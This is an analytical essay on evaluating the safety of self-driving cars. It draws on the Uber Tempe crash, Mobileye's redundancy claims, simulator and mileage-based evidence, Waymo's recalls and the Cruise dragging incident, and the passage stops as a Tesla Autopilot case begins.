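On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system, and one operator sat in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, published its investigation as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

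The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
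| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
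| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The system predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this. As the woman walked across the road, the software repeatedly predicted that she would stand still or move along a lane.

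Once the system recognised the emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, during which the car travelled about 19 metres. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The delay was supposed to give the system time to confirm the danger or the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. If the system still could not prevent a collision within its braking limits when the delay ended, it would sound an alarm and slow gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

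Those limits capped braking at 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching full strength would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. This fits Perrow's point that one safeguard can interfere with another, but engineers could solve this problem. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes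 priority.

The last safeguard was the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and begin a response that prevented the crash. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, the woman's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by the state of Arizona.

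| Layer | Condition that night | Dependence on other layers |
|---|---|---|
| Radar, lidar and cameras | Working | All supplied a single process that classified and tracked objects |
| Path prediction | Working as designed, but wrong | Lost an object's history whenever the classification changed |
| Uber's emergency braking | Delayed, then withheld | Waited for path prediction, then relied on the operator |
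| Volvo's emergency braking | Switched off | Used the same radar frequencies and brakes as Uber's system |
| Operator | Distracted | Had less reason to pay attention when the system usually drove well |
| Second operator | Removed about five months earlier | Would also have been a check on the first |
| Review of cabin video | Rare | Usually began only after somebody reported a possible violation |

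Counting these as seven safeguards would have been misleading. The three types of sensor did not provide separate predictions of where the woman was going, because the same software made that prediction for all of them. The operator's attention also depended on the automation. The NTSB cites research showing that people detect failures less reliably when a system seldom fails. Making one safeguard more reliable can therefore make another more likely to fail in the cases where the first one fails, which removes part of the expected benefit.

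Several of the gaps also shared an origin in the company. Uber's test division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no background in safety management. Removing the second operator let the company run more test cars. In the eleven months to February 2018, the company checked cabin video and identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy, but the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's video before the crash.

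Uber later made its software keep an object's history when its classification changed, removed the one-second delay and brought back the second operator. In its own simulation of the crash, the newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop.

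### Mobileye's two channels

Mobileye's design avoids one of the main weaknesses of Uber's by using two separate subsystems, one with only cameras and the other with only radar and lidar. Each forms its own picture of the road, so a tracking error in one does not spread to the other. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built development cars that can drive on either subsystem alone.

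Mobileye also says that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities of missing it. This is true only if their misses are independent. In *AV safety demands true redundancy*, it adds that testing the subsystems separately can take tens of thousands of hours of data instead of millions. Elsewhere Mobileye is more cautious and describes the combination as "believed to deliver" a longer time between failures.

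Mobileye's target is one critical failure in ten million hours. If failures are independent from hour to hour and between two subsystems, each subsystem can fail as often as once in about 3,160 hours, because 3,160 × 3,160 is about ten million. Showing this rate with 95% confidence takes about 9,500 failure-free hours for each subsystem, which is less test data than showing the ten-million-hour target directly.

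All of the saving in test hours comes from assuming independence. If the second subsystem fails in a tenth of the hours in which the first does, the car fails once in about 31,600 hours, more than 300 times as often as the target allows. Testing the joint failure rate directly would take about 30 million hours without a joint failure, the same as for a car with a single combined system. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would need 300 days. Butler and Finelli concluded more generally, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs.

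Mobileye would also have to consider failures outside the sensors. Two subsystems that perceive the road separately may still share a map, power supply, clock or brakes, and the software that combines their outputs can fail even when both subsystems work.

### What would settle the question

A much smaller test could show whether the assumption of independence is badly wrong. Researchers would collect cases in which the camera subsystem missed something critical and count how often the other subsystem missed it too. If the other subsystem caught all of 300 such cases, they could be 95% confident that its miss rate in these cases is below 1%. If its miss rate were 10%, they would expect about 30 joint misses. At one camera failure in 3,160 hours of driving, collecting 300 would take about 950,000 hours, or three months for a fleet of 1,000 cars.

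The test would need several precautions:

1. The researchers need a reference that does not come from either subsystem, such as staged obstacles in known positions or people who label the recordings afterwards. If both subsystems miss a pedestrian, comparing their outputs reveals nothing. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (October 2026) explains disagreements between camera and lidar detectors by the attributes of each object, which is useful for finding where one could correct the other.
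2. They should report results separately for conditions such as darkness, spray and partly hidden pedestrians, since a shared weakness in one condition can disappear in the average.
3. They should introduce faults that could affect both subsystems, including wrong calibration, an outdated map and a drop in voltage.
4. They should repeat the test after major updates. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging can make separate programs more reliable but also less diverse.

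A company could test its human operators in a similar way, by simulating faults that the automatic monitor misses and measuring how often the operators respond in time. It would have to run these tests during ordinary shifts, because operators who expect a test will pay closer attention.

Even a perfect result on 300 camera misses would show only that the two subsystems fail together less than once in about 316,000 hours. That would be strong evidence for using two channels, but the company's target would still be more than thirty times stricter than what it had shown.

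## Do performance metrics show that a system is safe?

Mobileye's ten-million-hour target is a metric for a whole car. Most metrics cover something smaller, such as the share of pedestrians a detector finds or the share of simulated junctions a planner crosses without a collision. Companies use both kinds to decide whether an update may go on the road. In advising continual validation, SEI assumes that good results on such tests mean good behaviour in use, and engineers have to check that assumption.

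### From a changed model to the whole fleet

Suppose a team has retrained the model that predicts what other road users will do. A typical release process would go like this:

1. The team runs the new version on regression scenarios, a library of situations that earlier versions handled correctly or that engineers have since fixed. A new failure stops the release until somebody has explained it.
2. It replays recorded drives. The new version receives the old sensor data, and engineers examine the moments when its decisions differ from the old version's.
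3. It runs closed-loop simulations and varies the speeds, weather and behaviour of other traffic.
4. It compares the results with thresholds it set beforehand, such as no collisions in the regression scenarios and at most 5% more hard braking.
5. It installs the new version on a small part of the fleet, then on more cars if nothing goes wrong.
6. It monitors the whole fleet afterwards and adds each new kind of failure to the regression scenarios.

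Software can do most of the first four steps overnight, so a team can test every change. But the library contains only situations that somebody has thought of or run into. Replay also becomes misleading as soon as the new version behaves differently from the recording. For example, if the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the recorded car behind doesn't react and drives through it.

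### Good scores and bad driving

A detector's accuracy says little about driving if it counts every mistake equally. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its mistakes change the plan. They trained a planner on recorded human driving, gave it first the correct list of objects in a scene and then the detector's list, and compared the results using

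score = sum over all plans of p × ln(p / q),

where p is the probability the planner gives to a plan when the list is correct, and q is the probability it gives to the same plan when the list comes from the detector. A score of zero means the detector's mistakes made no difference.

In an invented example, a planner can either brake or continue when a pedestrian steps into the road. With a correct list of objects, it brakes with probability 0.9. If the detector misses the pedestrian, that probability falls to 0.1, and the score is 1.76. In another scene, missing a distant parked car might lower the probability of braking from 0.10 to 0.08, giving a score of about 0.0025. A simple count of missed objects would treat the two mistakes as equal.

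Philion and colleagues selected scenes where their score disagreed with standard ones about which mistakes were worse. Human raters sided with their score 79% of the time. This supports using the score, but the raters judged only how bad the mistakes looked, and nobody drove a car with a detector that made them. The score also depends on the quality of the planner. If the planner ignored cyclists, a detector could miss every cyclist without lowering its score. A team that uses the score also can't evaluate the detector by itself, because a new planner may change the detector's score.

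Errors can also matter more when a network's output steers the car. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2020) tested networks that choose a steering angle from a camera image. The offline tests compared each angle with the correct one. The online tests let the network steer a simulated car and measured whether it stayed in its lane. The offline tests missed many of the safety violations found online, but large offline errors always led to severe violations online.

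The average size of a network's steering errors does not show whether they cancel out or add up. Suppose two networks each point a car 1 degree off course on average. One errs alternately to the left and right, so the car wobbles slightly. The other always errs to the left. At 20 m/s, this moves the car sideways by 0.35 metres a second, so it will have drifted 1.4 metres after four seconds if nothing corrects it.

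These networks were small and only controlled steering, but the newer end-to-end models and the *ContinualDrive* planners showed the same gap between scores on recordings and performance in closed-loop driving. A good offline score is therefore only a weak reason to release a system, although a bad score is a strong reason to stop a release.

### Simulated traffic in Apollo World

Closed-loop tests are only as good as the simulated world. *Apollo World*, published by Baidu's World Model Team in November 2026, describes a simulator with two main parts. The first controls the other road users, each of which has a destination and responds to the test car and to everybody else. The second generates what the car's ten cameras and four lidars would record. The driving software uses these images and scans to choose an action, and the other road users respond to it.

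Engineers can use the simulator to recreate a known failure and vary it, to check whether a fix works in more than one version of the event. They can also run what Baidu calls continuous virtual rides, in which the software must drive from a starting point to a destination without a reset, so a poor early decision can cause trouble later in the trip. These rides can take place in a city where Baidu has not yet launched, on streets missing from its recordings.

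Baidu tested the driving software from its Apollo Go robotaxis with two kinds of traffic. The table gives the share of scenes that the software completed without a collision.

| Test scenes | Traffic repeats the recording | Traffic responds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 92.32% | 98.94% |
| Recorded traffic conflicts | 0% | 93.68% |

The same software looks far safer when the simulated road users around it respond to what it does. Many of the collisions with recorded traffic were probably artefacts, such as a recorded car driving through a test car that had braked early. But responsive traffic can also hide real mistakes. If the test car cuts in dangerously and the simulated driver behind it brakes perfectly, the scene counts as a success. The pass rates alone cannot show how many of the avoided collisions were false alarms and how many were real mistakes that simulated drivers compensated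 for.

Some of *Apollo World*'s measurements make this a serious concern. In the last stage of training, the team penalised simulated road users for collisions. Their collision rate fell from 1.51% to 0.60%, but they also moved slightly less like real people, as measured by their average distance from recorded human paths, which rose from 0.74 to 0.78 metres. When the simulator is running, a separate planner can also take over from a simulated road user that is about to collide.

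The collision rate depends even more on how aggressively the simulated traffic drives. In a set of busy scenes, the rate of collisions with the main car was 2.1% with the most cautious traffic, 3.8% with the default and 15.6% with the most aggressive. A company could get a low rate by choosing cautious traffic, so a threshold for release means little unless it also specifies how aggressive the traffic must be.

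The evidence of realism is otherwise fairly good. *Apollo World* scored 0.75 out of 1 on Baidu's own data on a measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded driving. Of the road users it generated from scratch, 95.84% moved in physically consistent ways, compared with 96.33% of real ones. But between 3.4% and 3.9% of the moving vehicles it generated faced the wrong way, and about 2.3% of the vehicles overlapped another road user.

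None of these numbers measures whether software that fails twice as often in the simulator also fails twice as often on the road, which is the most important thing to know when deciding whether to release it. Baidu could test this during the road tests it still runs on each new version of its model, but the team would have to record the simulator's forecast for each kind of failure before the tests began.

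### How many miles are enough

Road tests before a release find frequent faults, but they are far too short to measure deaths. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked out how far a fleet would have to drive. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate r per mile, the probability of driving n miles without one is

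P(no deaths) = e^(−rn).

To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, the fleet must drive so far without a death that this result would have a probability of only 5% at rate r. That requires rn to be about 3, so

n = 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years without a death to show that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A single death would considerably increase the amount of driving needed.

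| What the company wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| The rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, after no deaths | 275 million |
| The same, after one death | 435 million |
| The same, after two deaths | 578 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% either way, if it is close to 1.09 | 8.8 billion |

Robotaxi fleets are now large enough to make the first of these distances realistic. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation of Waymo in October 2025, it noted that Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles that July and were adding about two million a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about two years and eight months, and the distance in the last row would take 85 years.

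But a fleet's software changes over two years and eight months. If a company releases a new version every six weeks, its fleet drives about 12 million miles on each version at that pace. At the human rate, the company would expect 0.13 deaths in that distance, so a version as dangerous as an average driver would have an 88% chance of causing none. Even a version three times as dangerous would have a 68% chance.

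A self-driving car company can add up the miles driven by all versions of its software only if it has reason to think that updates rarely make the car more dangerous, but the mileage was supposed to be the evidence for that. Restarting the count after every update would be too strict, because most of the software stays the same and years of safe driving are still evidence about it. A reasonable compromise would give earlier miles some weight, and less after a large change. However, the company can't work out how much less from the mileage alone, and even small changes can have large effects.

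### What the crash records of Waymo and Tesla allow

Injuries are far more common than deaths, so companies can compare their injury crash rates with those of human drivers much sooner. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that Waymo puts its cars' rate of injury crashes 80% below that of human drivers, with serious-injury crashes 91% below and crashes that injure pedestrians 92% below. Waymo published these figures in late 2025, based on 127 million driverless miles up to that September.

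The method is more careful than a comparison with the national average. Waymo compares the crashes it has to report to NHTSA with police-reported crashes in the same metropolitan areas. It adjusts the human figures for where its cars drive within each area, because some streets are much more dangerous than others. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who describe the method in a journal article on the first 56.7 million miles, found no type of crash in which Waymo's cars did significantly worse than human drivers.

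Waymo's human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or in old cars without automatic braking, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car must be smaller than its advantage over the average driver. A weaker criticism is that the benchmark is adjusted for crashes that police do not record, which NHTSA has estimated at about 32% of injury crashes. This adjustment makes human drivers look worse, but removing it would only reduce an 80% advantage to about 71%. Waymo's own staff also wrote the study, although outsiders can check much of the data.

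Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so a comparison that ends in September covers city streets and gives little information about freeways.

Tesla's published figures are much weaker evidence of its software's safety. They measure how far customers' cars travel between crashes with driver assistance switched on, when a human driver is supposed to correct the software's mistakes. Suppose the software makes a dangerous error every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 of every 100. The car will crash once every million miles with the driver, but might crash once every 10,000 without one.

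Drivers also tend to use assistance on easier roads. Suppose people have one crash per million miles on motorways and four in cities, and assistance makes no difference to either rate. If 90% of assisted miles but only 40% of other miles are on motorways, assisted cars will have 1.3 crashes per million miles and other cars 2.8, so assistance will seem to prevent more than half of crashes. Tesla's driverless taxis would allow a fairer comparison, but the company kept the crash descriptions in its 2025 reports to NHTSA confidential, so outsiders could not judge what had caused the crashes.

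### School buses

Waymo's cars became much better known for failing to remain stopped for school buses, a failure that hardly affects these comparisons. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In the incident that led to the October 2025 investigation, a Waymo car stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and down its other side, close to students getting off.

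NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation of how a software update went wrong in its driverless fleet. A long-standing feature made the cars move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that was waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

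The feature had worked without this problem before. A change to prediction disrupted another function that depended on it, much as Sculley and colleagues had warned. A better bus detector would not have helped, because the car had already recognised the bus and stopped or begun to stop. Waymo's pre-release tests evidently did not catch the problem.

Waymo's monitoring did reveal the problem, although slowly. The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. During October, engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often and found the cause. A safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Installation finished eight weeks after the first known case, and the fleet would have driven about 16 million miles in that time.

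Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. It covered 3,067 vehicles, and the filing listed 12 citations and no collisions. The company's safety board had also looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall anyway.

Others counted more incidents. On 24 November, NHTSA emailed Waymo about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether Waymo had developed a fix (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A company that tracked only collisions, and not citations or violations, would have seen no problem.

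The fix did not end the violations. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Austin officials had found at least three after 17 November, and the NTSB is investigating others from 12 and 14 January 2026. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the recall had worked. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

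The fix could have done a lot of good even if most of the incidents came after it. Suppose the fleet illegally passed four buses a week in the nine weeks before the fix and one a week in the 50 weeks afterwards. That would make 36 incidents before and 50 after, so 58% would come after the fix even though the weekly number had fallen by three quarters. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's total is hidden, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The later incidents may also have different causes, which the query is supposed to determine.

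### Closed freeway lanes

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes one event on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April in which Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and the next day Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

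Waymo gave two explanations for the events in May. Some cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The software had also put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, so a car might enter a closed lane to avoid one. The second problem resembles the school-bus fault, since in both cases the software prioritised one sensible goal over a more important one.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Waymo began resuming freeway trips on 25 June, and every driverless vehicle had the update by 29 June.

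The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a later recall report that lists at least eight similar incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. Within days, three cars entered freeway lanes closed off with cones.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department cited an incident in which three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another in which a car tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic. The restriction will remain in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo stopped its freeway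 trips in other states too.

On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that the incidents behind this recall had caused no collisions or injuries and that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other recall concerned junctions where police officers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished installing the fix for that problem on 6 November.

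News reports give different numbers of vehicles covered by the November recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488, which fits the "over 4,400" in Wilkins's article. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, but that is the number in the June filing.

| Recall | Problem | Vehicles |
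|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus is stopped | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Driving onto flooded roads | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 |
| November 2026 | Misjudging an officer's hand signals | 4,488 |

The rising numbers mostly reflect a growing fleet. They do not mean that each fault was more serious than the one before.

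### Why the average hardly moves

In the statement announcing the school-bus recall, Waymo also said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). That figure can be accurate even though the cars passed school buses illegally, because an illegal pass counts in a crash comparison only if the car hits somebody.

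Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a self-driving fleet has 0.8, or 80% fewer. Over nine weeks and 18 million miles, the fleet would have about 14.4 injury crashes, compared with 72 for human drivers. Now suppose a faulty update makes the cars pass 20 school buses illegally during that time, with a 1% chance of hitting a child each time. This adds 0.2 expected crashes and reduces the fleet's advantage from 80% to 79.7%. No statistical test could detect such a change, yet most parents would want those cars off the road until the company had fixed them.

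The comparison also counts collisions whether or not a careful human driver could have avoided them. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. According to NHTSA, the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. The comparison counts this collision against Waymo but none of the illegal passes in the recall report.

A fleet's mistakes are also less independent than those of human drivers. When one person misreads a set of cones, the driver behind may still read them correctly, but if hundreds of cars run the same software, a confusing closure can mislead one after another, as it did with seven cars on 18 May. Kalra and Paddock's formula treats each mile as an independent trial. If a single fault could cause several deaths in one night, a fleet would need more miles than the formula gives to show a low death rate, because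 a long safe record might only mean that the cars had not yet encountered the situation that triggers the fault.

The average still matters because, if Waymo's figures are even roughly right, replacing its taxis with human drivers would injure more people. A city that banned the taxis because of the school buses might make its streets more dangerous overall. But a regulator can restrict part of a service, as California did when it stopped only Waymo's freeway trips and left its city service alone.

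### What would settle the question

For a known problem, regulators need to know in what fraction of encounters with the situation a car fails. NHTSA's query would be much easier to resolve if Waymo reported, for each software version, how many stopped school buses its cars had encountered and how many they had passed. If a version handled 3,000 encounters without a violation, NHTSA could be 95% confident that its failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. A fleet of 3,000 cars would have that many encounters in a week if each car met one stopped bus a week.

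Someone outside the company would have to check the count, preferably against the school districts' records, because a car that fails to detect a stopped bus will not record an encounter. The same method would work for freeway closures, using a list of closures from the road authorities. Encounters at the same closure on one night should not count as independent.

For an ordinary update, Waymo could use its staged release as an experiment. It would install the new version on a random half of the cars in each city and compare both halves over the same weeks, so that weather, school holidays and roadworks affected them equally. With 3,000 bus encounters in each half, a fault that raised the rate of illegal passes from 0.1% to 1% would produce about 30 violations in the updated half and three in the other. Such an experiment would be unacceptable for a safety fix, because half the cars would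 keep software with a known danger. Waymo would have to test the fix with staged buses and in simulation, then install it on every car.

These metrics don't measure the failures that nobody has thought of yet. A company could estimate how many remain by counting the new kinds of failure its monitoring discovers per ten million miles, and it could publish that count. If the count falls steadily while the cars stay on the same kinds of road, the regression library is covering more of the failures that occur there. Waymo's move onto freeways would probably have made the count jump, and regulators could have asked the company to expand more slowly until it fell again.

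## Do checkpoints and records make anyone accountable?

A company can count and explain new kinds of failure only if it has kept the right data. SEI recommends checkpoints for restoring a working system, tracing a decision and justifying it. Each purpose needs different records.

To restore a system, engineers need a set of models, code, settings and maps that worked together before, but no sensor data. To trace a decision, they need to know what the sensors delivered at that moment, what each model output and what the car did. To justify a decision, somebody has to show that it was reasonable given what the company knew at the time. That requires test results, lists of known risks and the names of the people who approved the release, and hardly any of this is stored in the car. A trace might show exactly why a car braked late, but not whether the company should have released software that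 brakes late in such cases.

### One late braking decision

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 12 m/s when a pedestrian walks slowly into the road ahead. The car can brake at 6 m/s², starting 0.2 seconds after a command. At 24 metres, the detector reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.55, but the software discards detections below 0.6. At 14 metres, the confidence reaches 0.7, and the prediction model receives her position. The car's map still shows a fence that the city removed last month, so the model predicts that she will stay behind it. At 8 metres, a monitor triggers full braking, and the car hits her at about 8.8 m/s, or 32 km/h.

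| Record | What it contains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Images in which she is visible from 40 metres | Could the car have detected her earlier? |
| Detector's output and version | Confidence of 0.55 at 24 metres and 0.7 at 14 | Did the detector find her? |
| Configuration | A threshold of 0.6, raised from 0.5 two weeks earlier | Why did the prediction model not receive her position sooner? |
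| Map version | A fence along the pavement | Why did the model expect her to stay there? |
| Predictions and plans | No braking planned before 8 metres | What did the car intend to do? |
| Monitor alarms | One alarm, at 8 metres | Did the safeguard work, and was it early enough? |
| Timing | Brakes engaged 0.2 seconds after the command | Was any part of the system slow? |
| Human commands | No remote operator connected | Did a person contribute? |
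| Release file | The tests behind the new threshold, and who approved it | Was it reasonable to raise the threshold? |

Configuration settings, such as thresholds, are easy to leave out of the records because they are neither models nor code. The clocks also have to be synchronised. If the camera's clock runs 0.1 seconds ahead of the brakes' clock, investigators will misplace a car travelling at 12 metres per second by 1.2 metres.

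Investigators can use this record to work out what would have happened without each fault. Restoring the old threshold alone would have made no difference, because the prediction model would still have relied on the fence. Correcting only the map would have reduced the impact speed to about 2 m/s. With both corrections, the car would have stopped more than 9 metres short of her.

Even this complete record doesn't identify one faulty component. The car company could blame the map supplier, since a correct map would have almost prevented the collision. The supplier could reply that the car discarded a correct detection while it still had room to stop. As with the blender caption, several components contributed, and deciding who should have prevented the result requires judging what each party was responsible for.

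### Why a replay can differ from the drive

Investigators can check their explanation by feeding the saved sensor data through the same software, but the result may differ from the original run.

- The models run at the same time and exchange messages. An image that arrived just too late for a calculation in the car may arrive in time on a faster computer.
- Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order, and computers round after each addition. In standard arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Such differences rarely matter, but they can move a score across a threshold.
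- A tracker remembers earlier images. If the replay starts ten seconds before the crash, the tracker lacks anything it learned before that.
- The saved images may be compressed, so the models receive slightly different input.

Bosch and colleagues warn that data recorded with one version of the software may not be compatible with the next, so a company has to keep the old software and a computer that can run it.

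Saving the intermediate outputs during the drive makes investigators less dependent on replay. They can also run the replay many times. If the car brakes late in 30 of 100 replays, a single successful replay after a fix proves little, because the unfixed software would also pass 70% of the time.

### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The driverless car ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath.

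Cruise (2024) released an investigation that it and GM had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a partly redacted technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both documents in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The Cruise car starts tracking the pedestrian |
| −4.8 | It predicts paths for her and the other car that are consistent with a collision, but does not consider that they might collide |
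| −2.9 | The other car hits her, in view of a Cruise camera |
| −2.0 | The Cruise car loses track of her, then detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She enters its lane; braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The car sends steering and braking commands |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h and wrongly classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her |
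| 8.8 | It comes to rest after about 6 metres, because wheel slip has triggered a fault response |

Exponent had a very good trace to work from, and spent several days examining the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. According to Koopman, it identified no hardware or software failure. It concluded that the interactions were too complex to assign a single root cause. Cruise still recalled the collision detection subsystem in 950 driverless systems for repair (*Equipment Recall Report*, 2023).

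The records of what people knew were much poorer. Fortune (2024) noted that the investigation could not establish exactly what the remote assistance team saw that evening. According to notes from an internal review, one remote worker said they saw the woman thrown onto the car's bonnet, and another said they saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two workers only after Cruise's mass layoffs, and neither gave an interview. Cruise's incident database recorded who had opened it but not who had viewed the photographs of the scene.

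Cruise was also slow to use the data it had. Its full 45-second video, which showed the dragging, was ready at 2.14 am, but the system alerted nobody until it had processed the rest of the car's data more than four hours later. By then an engineer had worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved again, and told colleagues at 3.45 am.

### What Cruise told officials

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had planned to play the full video without explaining it. In three meetings, internet problems probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A forensic review could not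 determine which video Cruise had shown the department.

Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on 3 October. But NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024 states that Cruise left the dragging out of both its one-day and ten-day written reports, and first described it in a report on 3 November. Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 fine and an agreement to defer prosecution (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Cruise's admission deserves more weight on intent, partly because the firm's lawyers had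 not interviewed any of the officials.

The car's data therefore did not ensure that officials received an honest account. NHTSA could hold Cruise to account because the agency's rules required the company to describe in writing what happened after the crash, and the agency could compare that description with the video. If the rules had required only the video, Cruise could have argued that it had disclosed everything.

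### Benavides v. Tesla

Tesla's case shows what can happen when the maker controls the only easily accessible copy of a record. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and bent to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

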